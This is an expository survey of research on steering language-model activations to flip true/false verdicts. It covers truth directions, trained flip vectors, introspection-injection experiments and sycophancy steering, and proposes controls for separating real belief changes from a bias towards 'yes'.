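In several experiments, steering changed a model's verdict almost every time. The meaning of this result depends on where the steering direction came from and how the prompt asked for the verdict.

### Moving a statement from FALSE to TRUE

Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between prompts about Chicago and Toronto and found that the activations at the end of a statement affect the verdict. They then added truth directions to those activations in prompts about Spanish words. Each of these prompts gives two example statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new one such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. This statement is:". They had derived the directions from statements on other subjects, which the model read with no question attached.

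To measure the effect, let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over statements. The normalised indirect effect of adding a direction to false statements is

effect = (D_steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

Suppose D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, a gap of 1.2. If steering raises D for false statements to 0.42, an increase of 1.02, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model calls false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. A matching formula is used for the opposite test, which subtracts the direction from true statements.

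The table gives the results for difference-in-means directions.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
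| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the directions encode more than an answer word. The model was not about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" when it read the bare statements about cities, yet the directions changed its verdicts on Spanish vocabulary. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for this kind of experiment, reproduced the second-row result on the 13B model, obtaining 0.88 and 0.98 compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97.

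The last row is harder to explain. Its direction came from text that makes no factual claims, half of it ending in the most likely next token and half in the 100th most likely. Probes trained on this text did poorly at telling true statements from false ones, but steering with the direction still moved the model's verdict on false statements most of the way to "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because true statements about Spanish words are also much more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.95. The model might be calling a statement true because steering made it seem like more probable text.

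Negated statements would help distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for likely text. For statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' does not mean 'chair'", the correlation between truth and probability is −0.89, so a direction for likely text should no longer line up with truth.

In the fourth row, too, a more accurate probe steered less well. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements but cut the steering effect on the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26.

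### Training vectors to produce "Yes" and "No"

Yu and colleagues search directly for vectors that flip the answer. They tell the model to judge statements about cities, chemical elements and animals with "Yes" or "No", and they block every other output word. They then adjust a vector v to minimise a loss with three terms, while the model itself stays fixed:

loss = λ₁·L_add + λ₂·L_ablate + λ₃·L_retain

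- **L_add** is the average of −log p(Yes) on false statements after adding v. It is small when the model now answers "Yes".
- **L_ablate** is the average of −log(1 − p(Yes)) on true statements after ablating v. It is small when the model now answers "No".
- **L_retain** measures how much v changes the model's next 30 tokens on unrelated instructions, such as requests to summarise or rewrite a text.

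The weights λ₁ to λ₃ set how much each term counts.

They also look for cones in which every direction flips the answer. A cone contains every combination of several perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights. They test each cone by drawing 64 random directions from it. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

| Model | One direction | Two-dimensional cone | Three-dimensional cone | Five-dimensional cone |
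|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 27.1 |

Ablating one direction was enough to switch every answer in four of the five models. But the switching rate counts only changes from a truthful "Yes" to an untruthful "No" on true statements. The model can output only those two words, so a vector whose ablation made it say "No" to everything would also score 100%. The rate doesn't measure the other half of the training objective, which is turning "No" into "Yes" on false statements.

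The side effects were small. Yu and colleagues measured them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. On 200 unrelated prompts, the average divergence after ablation was between 0.026 and 0.045 for four models. For comparison, changing the probabilities of two words from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3 gives a divergence of about 0.026.

The low divergence values are partly a result of the method, since the loss penalises divergence and the researchers rejected any cone containing a vector with a divergence above 0.1. The prompts were also chosen to avoid factual disputes. A general push towards "Yes" could have little effect on a summary but a large effect on the answer to a yes/no question.

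### How a vector that only favours "Yes" could pass

Suppose v is a unit vector that encodes only the answer the model is about to give. Let g be the activation's component along v, with g = 2 before a "Yes" and g = −2 before a "No". Suppose also that the log-odds of "Yes", log(p(Yes)/p(No)), are 2g − 1. The −1 means that the model leans towards "No" when g = 0.

| Input | g | Log-odds of "Yes" | p(Yes) |
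|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| False statement | −2 | −5 | 0.01 |
| False statement, adding 4v | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| True statement, ablating v | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |

The addition loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, and the ablation loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. Both interventions reverse which answer is more likely, although v contains nothing about Paris, France or the truth of any statement. The third term can also be low, because a model summarising an article is not about to answer yes or no, so g is close to 0.

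*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies whether models can report concepts that researchers insert into their activations. It converted one of its trained vectors into words and found that the vector contained a general "YES" direction, which became prominent in the middle layers.

Yu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that their vectors do more than raise the probability of one word. Switching rates did not change significantly when they used "true" and "false", or "yes" and "no" in lower case. When they stopped blocking other words, steered models occasionally answered "Sí" or "Nein".

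The foreign words are better evidence than the comparison of labels, because a vector that raised only the score of the English token "Yes" would not be expected to produce "Sí". The comparison of labels is weaker if each pair of labels had its own trained vector, since each vector could then raise the score of its own label. At most, these results rule out a preference for a single token. "Yes", "true" and "Sí" all express assent, so a vector that makes a model more agreeable could produce any of them.

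The choice of training target also matters. Marks and Tegmark computed their directions from statements before measuring verdicts, while Yu and colleagues selected vectors for their effect on the verdict. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the ordinary difference in means, and the other vectors had almost no similarity to it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra vectors represent other aspects of factual reasoning, such as certainty, but they could also be other ways of producing the same answer word.

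The researchers couldn't find a useful cone for the sentiment of film reviews. This counts somewhat against that second explanation, because it shows that the method doesn't find a useful cone for every pair of labels. But they don't know why the method failed, and the reason could be specific to that task.

### Switching an answer that the prompt prescribes

Adarsh and colleagues report switching rates close to 100% for most of their models, with and without a background text. They computed a difference in means on 80% of each dataset, scaled it to length 1, and used it to steer replies on the rest. The datasets include political fact-checks, film plots and legal bills. The table shows the range across eight datasets.

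| Model | Labels switched without a text | Labels switched with a text |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 98–100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71–100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45–100% | 11–100% |

Llama fell below 100% on only one dataset. Qwen's rate was lowest on questions where the text contradicts what the model learned in training.

However, these are the same prompts that tell the model to support or refute a statement, here by starting its reply with "Yes" or "No", so the replies aren't the model's own verdicts. The researchers label each reply true or false according to the facts. A switch therefore means the model didn't follow the instruction, not that it changed its judgement of the statement.

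The mix of statements determines what a high rate rules out. Suppose the researchers always steer a reply away from its current label, and the vector only favours "Yes".

| Statement | Prescribed reply | Label of the reply | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | Yes | true | subtract | "No", so the label switches |
| true | No | false | add | "Yes", so the label switches |
| false | No | true | subtract | stays "No" |
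| false | Yes | false | add | stays "Yes" |

Such a vector would switch every label if all the statements were true, but only half in a balanced set. The difference in means is also more likely to contain a "Yes" component when the set is unbalanced. If 70% of the statements are true, 70% of the correct replies and 30% of the incorrect ones begin with "Yes", which leaves 0.4 of that component in the vector. In a balanced set, both shares are 50%, so the component cancels.

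A rate of 100% on a balanced set would be strong evidence that the vector does not simply push the model towards "Yes". The published rates pool true and false statements, which hides any difference between the two. Several of Qwen's rates are between 43% and 59%, about what a vector that simply pushes towards "Yes" would achieve on a balanced set, but a vector that was too weak could give the same rates.

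The rates are also the best each model reached across a range of layers and steering strengths. Strengths of 5 to 15 were enough for Llama and SmolLM, but Qwen needed 40 to 50. Very strong steering can flip answers for unrelated reasons. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models towards the opposite yes/no answer and, as a control, along a perpendicular direction. The control flipped fewer answers, but still a non-negligible number. Many of the tests ended early because the steered models stopped giving parseable answers.

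*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) controls for such general disruption by comparing the change in the verdict words with the change in the model's whole output. This helps to exclude a vector that disturbs everything equally, but it wouldn't exclude one that specifically favours "Yes", because "Yes" is one of the words that should change.

### Asking whether the statement is false

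A better way to separate these explanations is to ask about each statement twice, once with "Is it true?" and once with "Is it false?". The table assumes that the model answers every question correctly before steering and that the intervention is meant to make statements seem false.

| Statement | Question | Before steering | Shift towards "false" | Bias towards "no" | Reversal of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
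| Paris is in France. | Is it true? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paris is in France. | Is it false? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Germany. | Is it true? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Germany. | Is it false? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The first row is the ablation test that Yu and colleagues used, and all three explanations predict the same answer to it. Asking whether the true statement is false distinguishes a bias towards "no" from the other two explanations, but a reversal and a shift towards "false" still predict the same answer. Adding the false statement distinguishes these two, because a model that has shifted towards "false" still rejects the claim that Paris is in Germany, while a model that reverses every answer accepts it.

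Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the explanations either, because it falls to 50% for both the shift and the bias. The share of "no" answers distinguishes the shift from the bias, but it is 50% for both the shift and the reversal.

Real interventions may produce a mixture. Let Δ_T be the average change in the log-odds of "yes" under "Is it true?", and Δ_F the change under "Is it false?", for a set with equal numbers of true and false statements. If the effects simply add and are equally strong under both questions, then

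shift towards "true" = ½(Δ_T − Δ_F)

bias towards "yes" = ½(Δ_T + Δ_F)

For example, if steering lowers the log-odds by 5 under the first question and raises them by 1 under the second, the shift is −3 and the bias is −2. The intervention has moved the verdict towards "false", but two fifths of its effect under "Is it true?" is a push towards "no". A reversal moves true and false statements in opposite directions, so the changes can cancel out in these averages unless researchers calculate them separately for each group.

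The question should come after the statement, so that the activations at the statement's full stop are identical under both questions and the researcher can apply the same change to them. If the question comes first, the model may process the statement differently before the intervention. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) repeats the truth intervention on newer models, and its prompts would be easy to adapt because they end with "This statement is:". The paper also shuffles four labelled examples for each statement, so that a fixed order of labels can't favour one verdict.

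The model also has to understand the reversed question. In the study of acquiescence, Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to both "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" for nearly every definition. For such a model, the table's "before steering" column is wrong, and an intervention could appear to cause a bias towards one answer that the model already had. Another check is to ask unrelated questions with a known answer, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does for inserted concepts.

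Even a clean shift towards "false" may change only how the model labels a sentence. Both questions ask for a judgement on the same sentence, so an intervention could mark "Paris is in France" as false and change both answers consistently, while the model still uses Paris's real location to plan a journey. If the model uses likelihood to judge truth, a direction for unlikely text could also produce this pattern.

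### Steering vectors that favour certain answers

A steering vector's effect can depend on which answer word it has to produce, even when researchers balance the answers during training. Tan, Chanin and colleagues examined this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using 40 datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. Each question has two options, one matching the behaviour of interest. To build each vector, they filled in each option in turn, took the activation on the option's token, and averaged the differences between the activations for matching and non-matching answers.

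They then added multiples of this vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, at the last token of new questions. For each multiple, they measured the score of the matching answer's token minus the score of the other token. Steerability is the slope of this difference as the multiple increases. A positive slope means the vector works as intended, and a negative slope means it favours the opposite answer.

In the training data, the matching option was "A" as often as "B", or "Yes" as often as "No", so the answer words should have cancelled out of the vector. But Tan and colleagues found that steering was often much stronger towards one answer word than the other. It was generally stronger towards "Yes" than "No", though this varied between datasets, as did whether it was stronger towards "A" or "B".

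Suppose the slope is 3 when "Yes" is the matching answer and −1 when "No" is. The average is 1, so the vector appears to work. Splitting the slopes gives a behaviour effect of ½(3 − 1) = 1 and a push towards "Yes" of ½(3 + 1) = 2. Whenever the matching answer is "No", the push towards "Yes" outweighs the behaviour effect and the model moves the wrong way. In several of the real datasets, steering had the wrong effect on almost half of the questions, and the answer word or letter often explained much of the variation.

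The effect of an added vector depends on how later layers process it, and they may turn the same vector into a larger change for "Yes" than for "No". Correcting the model's original yes/no bias wouldn't solve this, because adding a constant to each answer's score doesn't change the slope. Balancing the training data further wouldn't help either, because the data were already balanced.

Joschka Braun and colleagues (2025) found similarly uneven effects in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which tested 36 of these behaviour datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering worked on average but moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

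They also made steering vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which used a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five solved examples, or a combination of these. The vectors had similar average effects, but the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Small samples can't explain the low similarities, because vectors made from 200 or more examples of one prompt type had similarities above 0.99. Two nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore change the same answers, so changing an answer with a vector doesn't show that the vector is the direction that represents the behaviour.

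Steering was more reliable when the differences between matching and non-matching activations pointed the same way across examples, and when the two groups overlapped little along the steering vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted in 2026, Braun (2025) argues that steering often fails because a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Simple city statements may avoid this problem because their true and false activations separate cleanly.

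Few of these datasets concern factual truth, so the wrong-way rates may not apply to the verdict experiments. But Marks and Tegmark's effect of 0.77 is an average, which could come from moving every statement 77% of the way or from moving some too far and others backwards. Reporting the change for each statement, split by the answer word it requires, would distinguish these cases.

A direction that works across many kinds of truth may not be the best one for changing a model's answers either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and found that directions specific to one kind of truthfulness usually made its answers more truthful, but the direction for sycophancy and the direction shared by all the kinds made them less truthful. Where steering helped, it seemed to make the model more confident in answers it already had right, with little sign that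 it corrected wrong ones.

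## Checking whether an intervention simply makes a model say yes

To catch an intervention that only pushes a model towards "yes", researchers can ask the reversed question or apply the same intervention while the model answers unrelated questions. Researchers who study introspection have developed the second check furthest. They add a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and ask whether the model notices an injected thought. They face the same control problem as researchers who study truth, because a "yes" could come from detecting the concept or from a general lean towards "yes".

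### Asking about an injected thought

The method comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for "bread", the researcher took the model's activation on "Tell me about bread." and subtracted the average activation for other words. In the prompt, the researcher told the model that thoughts could be injected and would be on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought and named the right concept about 20% of the time. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection.

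A model naming the right concept doesn't rule out a bias towards "yes", because a concept vector also makes the model talk about that concept. A vector for "bread" could first push the model to say "yes" and then make "bread" the concept it is most likely to mention.

As a control, the researcher injected the same vectors while the model answered unrelated questions to which it normally says "no", and the share of "yes" answers did not rise. But when the researcher asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. Only two of the responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

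### How an easy question can hide a bias

A logit is the score a model gives a word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" is the log-odds of "yes", so if these are the only options:

p(yes) = σ(gap)

The table shows what happens when an intervention adds 3 to the gap on two questions.

| Question | Gap before | p(yes) before | Gap after | p(yes) after |
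|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −8 | 0.03% | −5 | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | −1 | 27% | 2 | 88% |

The push is equally strong in both rows, but a researcher who counts answers would see it only in the second. A small shift b changes the probability p of "yes" by about b·p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is almost 600 times larger at a gap of −1 than at −8. If the control questions are much easier than the target question, the probability of "yes" could stay near zero on the controls whether or not the intervention favours "yes".

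There are two ways to fix this. One is to choose control questions on which the model is as uncertain as it is on the target question, so that equal shifts in the gap produce equal changes in probability. The other is to compare the gaps directly:

net effect = change in gap on the target question − change in gap on the control

If the gap rises by 3 on both the target and control questions, the net effect is 0. If it rises by only 1 on the control, the net effect is 2.

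### Clear, ambiguous and confusing questions

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) uses control questions that vary in difficulty. The researchers injected concept vectors into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, then removed them before asking about the injection, so the model could detect it only from information stored at earlier tokens. They measured the probability of "yes" directly, using six versions of the prompt with different background text. The table gives the largest change in that probability for each kind of question.

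| Kind of question | Number | Example | Largest change in p(yes), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly "no" | 16 | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | under 0.2 |
| Clearly "yes" | 8 | Is the Earth a planet? | under 0.2 |
| Ambiguous | 6 | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| Confusing | 4 | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |
| Introspection | 1 | Do you detect an injected thought in your previous message? | 39.1 |

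With a background text arguing that language models can introspect, injection raised "yes" by 39.1 points, from 0.8% to 39.9%. With no background text, injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

The clear questions are only weak evidence against a general push toward "yes". Raising "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% takes a shift of about 4.4 in the gap, but the same shift would raise "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on any question whose gap starts below about −10.6.

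The ambiguous questions are a better test, because adding 4.4 to a gap of 0 would take "yes" from 50% to 99%. The actual change was at most 8 points, which is evidence that the intervention doesn't push every question equally toward "yes". But 50% is the average for the six questions, and the model could be confidently answering "yes" to some and "no" to others. Knowing the starting gap for each question would settle this. There are also only four confusing questions, so if one switched completely from "no" to "yes", their average would rise by 25 points.

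With several of the background texts, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the introspection question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge that injection may interact with uncertainty.

The researchers also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Across 16 prompts, these raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction. However, they made every concept vector by contrasting "Please talk about" the concept with "Please talk about anything", so the vectors could share a component that favours "yes" and that random vectors would not have.

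Their best evidence against a yes bias comes from giving the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and asking which one they had injected. With the most successful prompt, activations near the end of the model pointed to the right number 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". A push towards "yes" can't explain how the activations indicate the right number in a shuffled list. But the result shows only that information about the concept persists in the activations, not that this information causes the model to say "yes".

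### Absurd questions that resemble the real one

A bias might also appear only in prompts like the one in the experiment. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested for this with two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B.

They first asked 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", which are the clear and confusing "no" questions in the table above. Each model answered each question 750 times with an injected concept. Most answers stayed "no". Among the questions that the models had answered correctly without an injection, only two showed a clear rise in "yes" answers. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of trials, and Llama said that snakes have eyelids in 11.2%.

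A control question can have a clear answer for one model but not for another. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues listed the question of whether ordinary household fires can destroy diamonds as a clear "no", but both models initially said "yes". With an injection, "yes" fell to 51.5% for Qwen and 30.1% for Llama, whereas a push towards "yes" would have raised it.

Lederman and Mahowald then kept the wording of the experiment but changed what it was about. In one version, the researcher claims to be able to make the model feel that it has hands, says this will happen on half the trials, and asks whether the model has hands it can feel. In another, the researcher asks whether Donald Trump is injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. With an injection at one layer and strength, Qwen said "yes" to the hands question 29% of the time and to the cow question 16.3% of the time. Without an injection, it always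 said "no" to the cow question.

These rates are lower than the 30% to 60% for injected thoughts in the same range of layers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen detects something. But subtracting one rate from the other doesn't measure how much it detects, because the questions may start from different gaps.

The gaps could have been small even though the model never said "yes" without an injection. The researchers sampled answers with two common settings that both favour the likelier word. A temperature of 0.7 divides the gap by 0.7, so a gap of −1 becomes −1.43 and the probability of "yes" drops from 27% to 19%. A top-p of 0.8 then keeps only the likeliest words that together reach 80%. "No" alone has 81%, so the model never says "yes". Adding 3 to the original gap makes "yes" the only word left. If the first word settles the answer, "yes" therefore goes from 0% to 100% on this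 question, but the same shift leaves it at 0% on a question with a gap of −8.

Lederman and Mahowald also measured a ratio showing how strongly the activations in successive layers favoured "yes" over "no". Injection mostly lowered this ratio for the unrelated questions. For the question about an injected thought, it raised the ratio far above its usual level in the middle layers, even on trials where the model finally answered "no". This is better evidence than the answer counts against a general push towards "yes", but it doesn't cover the questions about hands or the cow.

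In another control, the model read a transcript of the experiment and judged whether someone had injected a thought into a different model. The transcript contained no evidence either way. At many layers, injecting a concept into the model made it say "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. At some early layers it said "yes" more often about itself, which an earlier version of the paper interpreted as a sign of direct access to its own states.

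The researchers later withdrew that interpretation. The transcript had made the prompt much longer, and "yes" also became rare when they asked about the model itself in an equally long prompt. When they asked about another model in a short prompt, "yes" was much more common than in the long one, though often still less common than when they asked about the model itself. A control question therefore needs to match the target question in length and layout as well as difficulty.

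### Comparing logits instead of answers

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B at eight layers and five strengths, for a total of 40 settings. In each, they compared how much the logit gap changed for "Did you detect an injected thought at SENTENCE 1?" with how much it changed for questions with an obvious "no" answer, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

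The changes for the introspection question and the control were almost identical in every setting. Their correlation was 0.999, and the average difference between them was −0.006 logits, with a spread of 0.033. The near-zero difference shows that the introspection question had no extra effect. The correlation alone wouldn't show this, because it would be just as high if the introspection question always changed by twice as much as the control.

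However, an appendix gives the same two figures for a different control question and different settings, and concludes that the model's "yes" does reflect sensitivity to the injection. The two passages can't both be right. The main text is more convincing because it also reports that all 40 points lie on the line where the two changes are equal.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong describe similar results. *Introspection or confusion?* found the same pattern for introspection and control questions in Mistral 22B and several smaller models. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that injection in open models raises the logit of "YES" even for "Is the Earth flat?"

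The first post attributes the effect to confusion instead of a bias towards "yes". A bias adds the same amount to every gap, while confusion shrinks every gap towards 0. The table compares a bias that adds 3 with confusion that divides each gap by 4.

| Original answer | Gap before | After bias | After confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −4 (2% "yes") | −1 (27%) | −1 (27%) |
| Yes | 4 (98%) | 7 (99.9%) | 1 (73%) |

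Questions whose correct answer is "no" can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict more "yes" answers. When the correct answer is "yes", only confusion makes "yes" less likely, so the drop in "yes" on the diamond question fits confusion better. The controls in Hahami and colleagues' main test all had "no" as the correct answer, so the rise in "yes" answers they found could have either cause.

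They avoid the problem with tasks that don't use "yes" or "no". In one, they inject a concept into one of several sentences and ask the model which one. They move the injection through every position so that a preference for one number doesn't raise the score. With five sentences, where guessing scores 20%, Llama-3.1-8B reached about 88% at its best layer and strength. With ten sentences, where guessing scores 10%, it averaged only 16.8% over all settings. So the model can use some information about the injection, even though its yes/no answers didn't show this.

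A similar design could work for truth. Researchers could steer the activations on one of two statements, ask the model which statement is true, and then repeat the test while steering the other statement. A vector that only makes the model more likely to say "yes" should not make it more likely to choose the steered statement.

### Testing both sides of an opinion

An intervention can also make a model say "no" too often. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this with steering meant to reduce sycophancy. The usual test only checks whether the steered model agrees less with users' opinions, so a model that has become more honest and one that disagrees with everything would both pass.

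Buchan has the user take both sides of each topic in separate conversations. The user says "I think: cats are better than dogs" or the reverse, and asks for a YES or NO. A model that agrees both times is following the user. Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but usually disagreed when the user took the opposite view, so its agreement reflects a stable view rather than sycophancy.

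This test differs from the reversed question in that it changes the statement and always asks "Do you agree?" On factual topics, one side is correct, and the model should keep agreeing with that side.

Buchan tested 25 topics, from pets to whether the Earth is flat. The steering vector was twice the difference in means, pointing from agreement to disagreement. Agreement with opinions that have no obvious right answer fell by 92% for one side and 75% for the other. But agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real, also fell by 20%. Testing only the false statements would not have revealed this drop, because the model almost never agreed with them even before steering.

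Buchan then compared sycophantic answers with correct factual ones that started at similar rates of agreement, 93.2% and 95.7% respectively. Steering reduced the rate by 88.9% for sycophantic answers but only 14.3% for factual ones. Buchan concludes that the direction is not specific to sycophancy, but doesn't suppress all agreement uniformly either.

The logit example weakens the second half of that conclusion. Suppose the logit gap is 2.6 for a question about cats and dogs (93% "yes") and 6 for a question about the Earth (99.8%). Subtracting 5 from both leaves "yes" at 8% and 73%. In separate tests at the same steering strength, Buchan measured 9% for sycophantic answers and 72% for correct facts. An equal shift away from "yes" could therefore produce the unequal drops. The factual average of 95.7% doesn't rule this out, because it could combine several facts near 100% with a less certain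 one. Buchan also suggests that agreeing with both sides may be a sign of shallow agreement rather than sycophancy.

Buchan suggests another explanation for the model's lost agreement with facts. Earlier research found that steering vectors for apparently harmless behaviours can change how often a model complies with harmful requests, depending on how closely the vector aligns with a direction for refusal. The disagreement vector might also overlap with that direction. If so, the "NO" could be a partial refusal by a model that still knows the Earth's shape.

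Buchan did not test whether the overlap with refusal is the cause. One could remove the refusal component from the steering vector and repeat the experiment. If agreement with facts then stayed high while sycophantic agreement still fell, that would support the refusal explanation. If both fell as before, the overlap would not be the cause.

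## Whether a steered belief carries over to other claims and free answers

Reversed questions and well-matched controls can show that an intervention does more than favour "yes", but not that it changed a belief. If an intervention really made a model believe that Paris is in Italy, other answers should change too. The model should say that most Parisians speak Italian and that the road from Berlin to Paris crosses the Alps, and neither answer needs a "yes" or a "no". (The currency would be a poor test, since both countries use the euro.)

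### What unchanged consequences would mean

Suppose a steered model says that Paris is in Italy but still says that Parisians speak French. The simplest explanation is that the intervention changed only whether the model labels that sentence true or false. The model could also be recalling "French" directly from the word "Paris", without using anything stored at the end of the steered statement. A researcher can test this by telling the model to assume that Paris is in Italy. If the model still answers "French", the question can't detect a changed belief.

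The same check gives a scale for the result. With P for the probability of "Italian":

carry-over = (P_steered − P_unsteered) / (P_told − P_unsteered)

If the probability of "Italian" is 4% without steering, 14% with steering towards the claim "Paris is in Italy", and 54% when the model is told to assume that claim, steering raises the probability by 10 percentage points and the instruction raises it by 50. The carry-over is therefore 10/50, or 0.2. The unsteered prompt must also contain the sentence "Paris is in Italy", because mentioning Italy alone can make "Italian" more likely. Steering should not change the model's answers to questions about Madrid.

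It is also better to steer a model to treat a false statement as true than to treat a true one as false. If a model stops treating "Paris is in France" as true, there is no particular reason to expect it to answer "Italian".

### Moving a premise

*Truth-value judgment in language models* contains the experiment closest to this test. Its prompts use school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt first labels some premises as correct, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, and then labels one of the answers as correct or incorrect. The premises entail "December" and contradict "June".

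The researchers steered Llama-2-13B in layers 8 to 14 by subtracting a truth direction from the activations on the word "correct" after each premise and on the full stop that follows it. The subtracted vector was as long as the distance between the average true and false activations. If the model uses this direction to draw conclusions, "December" should look less true and "June" more true.

Steering lowered the probability of entailed answers by about ten percentage points at most and raised the probability of contradicted answers. Directions from logistic regression had less effect than those from difference in means or a variant of CCS.

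Because the two answers move in opposite directions, the effect can't be explained trivially by attention copying part of the subtracted vector to later tokens, which would push both answers the same way. The scoring also cancels any equal change in p(x+) and p(x−), where x+ calls the answer correct and x− calls it incorrect, because the probability of an answer is the average of p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), as in CCS.

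Ten points is a modest effect. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, adding the premises raised the average probability that one difference-in-means probe assigned to entailed answers from 0.49 to 0.71, a gain of 22 points. The two figures come from different models and aren't directly comparable, but the intervention appears to have removed only part of what the premises contribute.

However, the probabilities come from a probe along the same direction used for steering. The result shows that a premise's position along this direction affects a later claim's position, but the model's written answers might not change, because the model might not use this direction when it generates text.

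The result also doesn't establish what the direction represents. It could encode "the text presents this as correct" instead of "this is true". Steering on the word "correct" might then make the model process the premise as though the text had called it incorrect, which would also make "December" less likely without changing what the model believes about New York.

Irrelevant text also changes the probes' scores. For probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed an answer's probability about as much as the real premise did. A change in the score is therefore weak evidence unless the logical relation determines whether the score rises or falls, as it did in the steering experiment.

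For a stronger test, a researcher could use the same prompts, steer the premises, ask for the month and compare the probabilities of "December" and "June". This would measure the model's own answer without a probe or the words "correct" and "incorrect", either of which steering might favour.

### An early attempt to steer free answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of steering on free answers in *Inference-Time Intervention*, using TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions. On LLaMA-7B, probes were 40 percentage points more accurate at recognising true answers than the model was at giving them, and the researchers wanted to close this gap.

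Attention in each layer consists of many separate units called heads. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each head's output at the end of a question and answer. Many heads were at chance, while the best reached 83.3% on held-out answers. They then steered only the most accurate heads, adding

α·σ·θ

to each head's output. Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is how much its activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength. With σ = 0.2 and α = 15, for example, the output moves by 3. They repeated this at every token of the answer, so the intervention affects whatever the model writes and not one particular claim.

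TruthfulQA measures the effect of steering in two ways. The multiple-choice version compares the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers and counts a success when a truthful one is the most probable. In the free-answer version, the model writes its own answer, and two other models trained for the purpose judge whether it is true and whether it is informative. On free answers, steering raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

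Steering may move a truthful answer to the top of a given list without making it the answer the model would write. In free text, a model can also avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. A model that always replies "I have no comment" scores 100% for truthfulness and 0% for informativeness, so Li and colleagues mainly report the product of the two scores.

The product of the true and informative rates can be well above zero even when no answer is both true and informative. If half the answers are "I have no comment" and the other half are confident falsehoods, both rates are 50% and the product is 25%. *IDEEA* (2026), whose method chooses a steering direction for each input, reports that the earlier method can collapse into refusals in practice. Its own method had the largest gain in the combined score across six models.

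### True answers that look different

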